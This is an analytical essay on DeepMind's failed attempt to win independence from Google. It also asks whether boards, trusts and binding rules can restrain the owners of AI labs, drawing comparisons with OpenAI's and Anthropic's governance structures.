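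The deal fell apart after April 2018. According to Mallaby, Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, also turned the founders down, so they had no rich new ally to strengthen their position.

Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products. He had called it the key to the company's future, as Fudzilla reports, and by 2018 Google was building machine learning into search, advertising, translation and its phones. A chief executive who believed this could hardly let the company's best researchers answer to somebody else. His split partly solved the problem by giving Google the applied work. But a method that looks like pure research one year may be in a product the next, and both sides would have wanted it.

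Google also told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money it had put in, according to Olson's report for the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google had covered large losses for years, but it had bought the company knowing that DeepMind had almost no products and that its founders wanted unusual limits on the owner. The spending is therefore a better argument for a licence or a share of the profits than for permanent sole control.

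The founders held that AGI should not be controlled by one company's shareholders. A system able to do most intellectual work would affect people who had never bought a share or used a Google product, and Alphabet's directors had no duty to put those people first. Page and Brin, however, held a majority of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares, and could have supported a separation even if other investors disliked it. DeepMind's future therefore depended much more on the two of them and the managers they trusted than on the stock market.

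The founders had a harder time explaining how their alternative would work. Suleyman wanted the new rules with Google to be legally binding, Olson writes, but neither he nor the other leaders could say how. Employees got no clear answer on whether DeepMind could sue if Google later used its AI for military purposes. The leaders asked staff to draft guidelines against using the technology for human rights abuses or "evil" purposes, but no one could say exactly what counted as evil. Lawyers can work on such problems by drafting a licence that lists forbidden uses, gives an outsider the right to inspect, and ends automatically after a breach. But Google would have had to accept those terms, and Project Maven had just shown that military uses were no longer hypothetical.

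Some employees also wondered whether the founders wanted to protect the world from misuse of AI or mainly to keep control of it themselves while spending Google's money. Olson reports that fewer than a dozen people worked on ethics at a time when DeepMind had nearly a thousand staff. The company had told Wired that its ethics team would grow to 25 within a year, but it reached only about 15. A former executive blamed this on the leadership's preoccupation with separating from Google. The figures support a fair criticism of DeepMind's priorities, though they leave out researchers working on the technical safety of future systems, which was closer to what worried Hassabis and Legg. The founders' motives also matter less if the structure binds them too, which is another reason to care about who would have chosen the independents.

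### The end of the talks

Much less is known about the last three years. According to Olson, managers kept telling staff that the separation was six months away, but six months would pass and nothing would change. Engineers began to doubt it would ever happen.

In the meantime Google took over DeepMind Health, a transfer announced in November 2018. This gave Google part of the applied work it would have received under Pichai's split, but without an independent research company being created in return. Suleyman, who had led the health work and pressed for binding rules, left DeepMind in 2019 for Google, where he joined the team developing LaMDA, an early chatbot. Hassabis and Legg were then the only founders still at the lab. At the end of that year Pichai replaced Page as head of Alphabet, so the executive who most needed DeepMind's research for Google's products also ran the parent company.

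Hassabis told staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over. The Wall Street Journal broke the news in May. According to the Journal's account, as summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's leaders had made proposals that included turning part of the lab into a separate company and adopting a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Instead they got Google's review board, of which Suleyman was already a member.

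In an upbeat public statement, DeepMind said it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". This roughly fits the plan for an Alphabet company, but it omits the plan to raise $5 billion and leave. "Operational autonomy" is also a modest claim, since it covers how a lab does its work but not who owns the results.

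Later in 2021 Alphabet did create a separate company from DeepMind's research, Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. Hassabis has run it from the start and, according to Axios, still leads it after giving up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Neither of the objections that Alphabet's executives had raised against an independent DeepMind applied to Isomorphic, because a drug company can find customers outside Alphabet and Google's search engine does not depend on its products.

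## Whether formal structures can restrain the owner of an AI lab

Hassabis spent years trying to get a formal structure that could restrain Google, and he no longer thinks it was the right goal. Mallaby's history of DeepMind gives his reasons, and also reports that Suleyman judged the talks futile. Someone can think the talks were futile and still believe an independent board would have been worth having. Hassabis doubts the structure itself, on four grounds:

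1. A board would probably fail at the decisive moment, when the lab had a powerful system and the directors had to stop its owner from using it.
2. Rules that people fix years ahead draw lines in the wrong places.
3. Bargaining for "trustless" safeguards, meant to work even if the other side is untrustworthy, damages trust.
4. An insider whom the owner trusts can influence decisions.

He concludes that his influence inside Google protects safety better than a formal structure would. This is a convenient conclusion for someone who lost the negotiation and stayed, but it could still be right.

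His objections to boards and to fixed rules are awkward to combine. Companies set up boards so that people can judge cases nobody foresaw, and they fix rules in advance so that less depends on anyone's courage in the moment. If both fail, the only remaining check may be a trusted insider. But the insider also has to make a judgement under pressure, usually with less legal protection than a director.

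### How boards have behaved under pressure

OpenAI provides the best evidence for Hassabis's doubts about boards. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On November 17 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

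The directors gave in, though no court had overruled them, because OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors never gave employees a full explanation. But they were not trying to stop a dangerous system, so the episode is an imperfect test of what Hassabis fears. If they had been able to point to a specific danger, they might have kept more of the staff on their side.

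On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult uses of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on April 4, before its first meeting. The council could only have given advice, so its cancellation is weak evidence about boards with decision rights.

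*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, treats membership as one of five choices in designing a board. The others are the board's responsibilities, legal structure, resources, and how it makes decisions, including whether they bind the company. Google's council failed over its membership, but a council with better members would still have had no power to block a project.

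DeepMind's health panel better shows what can happen to outsiders who do their job. Its unpaid reviewers could commission audits and publish their findings. In June 2018 they urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Alphabet. Five months later Google announced that it was absorbing the health division, and DeepMind conceded that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure in future. The panel's critics included Brin, one of Alphabet's two controlling shareholders. The reviewers had publicly raised the right question, but they had no power to keep the division separate from Google.

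None of these bodies was the 3-3-3 board that DeepMind's founders wanted. That board was never created, so Hassabis is predicting the failure of an untested institution. Google's long resistance is some evidence against his prediction, because a company has little reason to fight a board it expects to give in whenever the stakes are high. Google may also have feared that the board would constantly interfere with ordinary products and still miss the real danger.

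### Whether the ban drew the wrong line

Hassabis has a fair case that the 2014 ban on military use was too broad. In his own wording, it covered every military or intelligence purpose. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect hospitals from hackers, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so the ban would arguably have ruled out some of the cyber defence work that Hassabis now favours.

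But the founders were right to focus on military and intelligence uses of AI, and they did so more than a decade early. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 centred on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the original ban would clearly cover both if the customer were a military or intelligence agency. Google and the founders could have narrowed the ban to permit defensive work and kept the rest, but there is no public evidence that they did. From what is known, the ban failed more because it lacked an independent enforcer than because of its wording. With an enforcer, Google would at least have had to negotiate an exception.

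Restricting the ethics board to AGI was a more serious mistake, because the disputes that divided the lab were about existing systems. As Biddle emphasised, even Liguori's resignation had nothing to do with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

Rules can leave some of the judgement until later. Parts of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had. The panel could make mistakes, but neither company could settle the question by choosing a convenient definition.

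Mallaby defends Google differently, arguing that competition among labs made the military ban unrealistic. Competition explains well why Google wanted to be free of the ban, but it is a less convincing reason why the ban could not have held, because a binding promise is meant to hold even when keeping it puts a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic accepted that disadvantage when it kept its limits in 2026, though it could not stop the Pentagon from buying from Google.

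### Bargaining and trust

The founders' plan to leave and their premature announcement at Aviemore probably gave Google's executives more reason for distrust than the request for a board did, though asking for protection against a partner can also sour a relationship.

When DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google in 2014, they also asked for two unusual safeguards. Google still covered the lab's losses for years and let it choose much of its own research. Buyers and sellers often write down what will happen if they fall out, and few take it as an insult. The later request for independence was harder to accept because Google already owned what the founders wanted it to give up.

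Trust also belongs to particular people. A contract would have survived the change from Page to Pichai, provided that someone could enforce it.

### What a trusted insider can do

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined lab, which gave him more authority inside Google than his plans for independence would have. Fortune (2023) reported that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management, and described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind. In his announcement on Google's blog, Pichai argued that a single team with Google's computing power would make faster progress and build more capable systems more safely.

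The merger is a good argument for Hassabis's position. The 3-3-3 board would have directed only DeepMind, and Google Brain could still have built AGI outside its control. As head of the combined lab, Hassabis could shape most of Google's advanced AI. But the merger also made any later separation much harder, since DeepMind's researchers now shared projects and code with other Google researchers.

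It is difficult to tell what Hassabis achieved with this authority. Insiders persuade their colleagues in private, and a dangerous project that he talked them out of might leave no trace. The public decisions offer little evidence of his influence. Google dropped its prohibition on weapons work in 2025 and signed the Pentagon agreement in 2026, both while he ran the lab. He may have agreed with both decisions, in which case they do not show that he lacked influence. They would instead point to a different weakness, that a safeguard consisting of one person's judgement changes whenever that person's views change.

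Less senior insiders had little success. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking the lab to end military access to its technology and set up a new body to prevent future access. Three months later Google had done none of what they asked, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

Hassabis's position changed in August 2026, when he became chairman and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, wrote that the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis said that he would advise the lab's leaders. No one has reported that the chairman can block a project or a contract, so he appears to have given up decision rights for an advisory role. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist, and executives higher in the group may listen to him more as a result.

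Google was under commercial pressure at the time. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and Pichai told staff they had to accelerate. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Brin had addressed hundreds of employees in April and urged the lab to move faster. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute the change of leadership to the delays. In a memo quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that they must also work with "absolute intention and velocity".

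One engineer told Nolan that the lab's loss of independence was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in California, and Hassabis works in London. Google denied that power was moving to California and said that much of the lab's leadership would stay in London.

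The August change may have been smaller than the job titles suggest. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that it meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Mallaby agreed that it formalised existing practice, according to 赵's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*. If they are right, the change was not a sudden demotion, but the insider on whom the argument relies had already been less involved in daily decisions than his title implied.

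The same account reports that Hassabis wants to spend more time on regulation. In July 2026 he proposed that AI companies regulate themselves through an American-led body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. He has therefore not given up on formal rules altogether. A body that covered every major lab would partly address Mallaby's point about competition, since no company could win business by dropping a restriction that its rivals had kept.

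Later in August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a team that assessed AI's risks and social effects out of Google DeepMind. The team of about 90 people would join the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Its work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared that they would lose access to the developers' work and no longer know which questions to ask. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that several asked to transfer to research teams staying in the lab, and Google refused.

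Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models. This is a reasonable aim, especially if the teams had been duplicating work. But in 2024 the company had moved other responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. The staff who objected in 2026 were worried about losing that closeness. Either arrangement could work well, but Google could choose between them without the consent of the testers or anyone outside the company.

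### Questions for founders of other labs

The lessons that follow are inferences from DeepMind's history, with OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman has proposed them.

Founders should settle who will control the company before they sell it or come to depend on one investor. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust while it was still independent. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. In May 2025 they appointed the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board. Most of Anthropic's investors bought shares after the company had announced its plan for the trust. They include Google, which in 2025 owned about 14% of Anthropic without voting rights or a board seat, according to court filings. Google was evidently willing to fund an AI lab it did not control, though it had no control over Anthropic to give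 up.

OpenAI had to renegotiate after investors had put in billions. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But when the structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves.

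Someone must also be able and willing to sue to enforce a promise. At DeepMind, the likely candidates all depended on Google. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose jobs do not depend on the company. Anthropic's arrangement relies more on insiders. According to the lawyers who helped design the Trust, the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce its terms. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Neither arrangement allows members of the public to sue a lab for putting profit ahead of safety.

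A lab's need for money can weaken even a well-designed board. The ten years of funding in DeepMind's second term sheet might have run out before the lab reached AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI have many investors, so no single one can cut off all their money, but they still depend on a few companies for computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, casts doubt on whether structures like theirs can reliably withstand the pressure for profit. Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Dean has said that it might make decisions against its purest financial interests, but Google is both an investor and its cloud provider.

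The people who control the lab also need its staff to stay. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep employees who wanted to follow him. Suleyman's next company, Inflection AI, was a public benefit corporation too. In 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his colleagues and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection still had its legal purpose after most of the people pursuing it had left. A board that may have to stop a popular chief executive should therefore explain its role to employees well in advance, and the lab should avoid pay schemes under which employees would lose a lot of money if the board stopped a release.

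Founders should also publish the terms of these structures. When Anthropic described its Trust in 2023, it disclosed that shareholders could override the trustees but not how large a majority they would need, so outsiders could not judge how secure the trustees were. The attorneys general published OpenAI's main commitments, so anyone can compare the company's conduct with them. DeepMind's employees had no published terms to consult when Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon.
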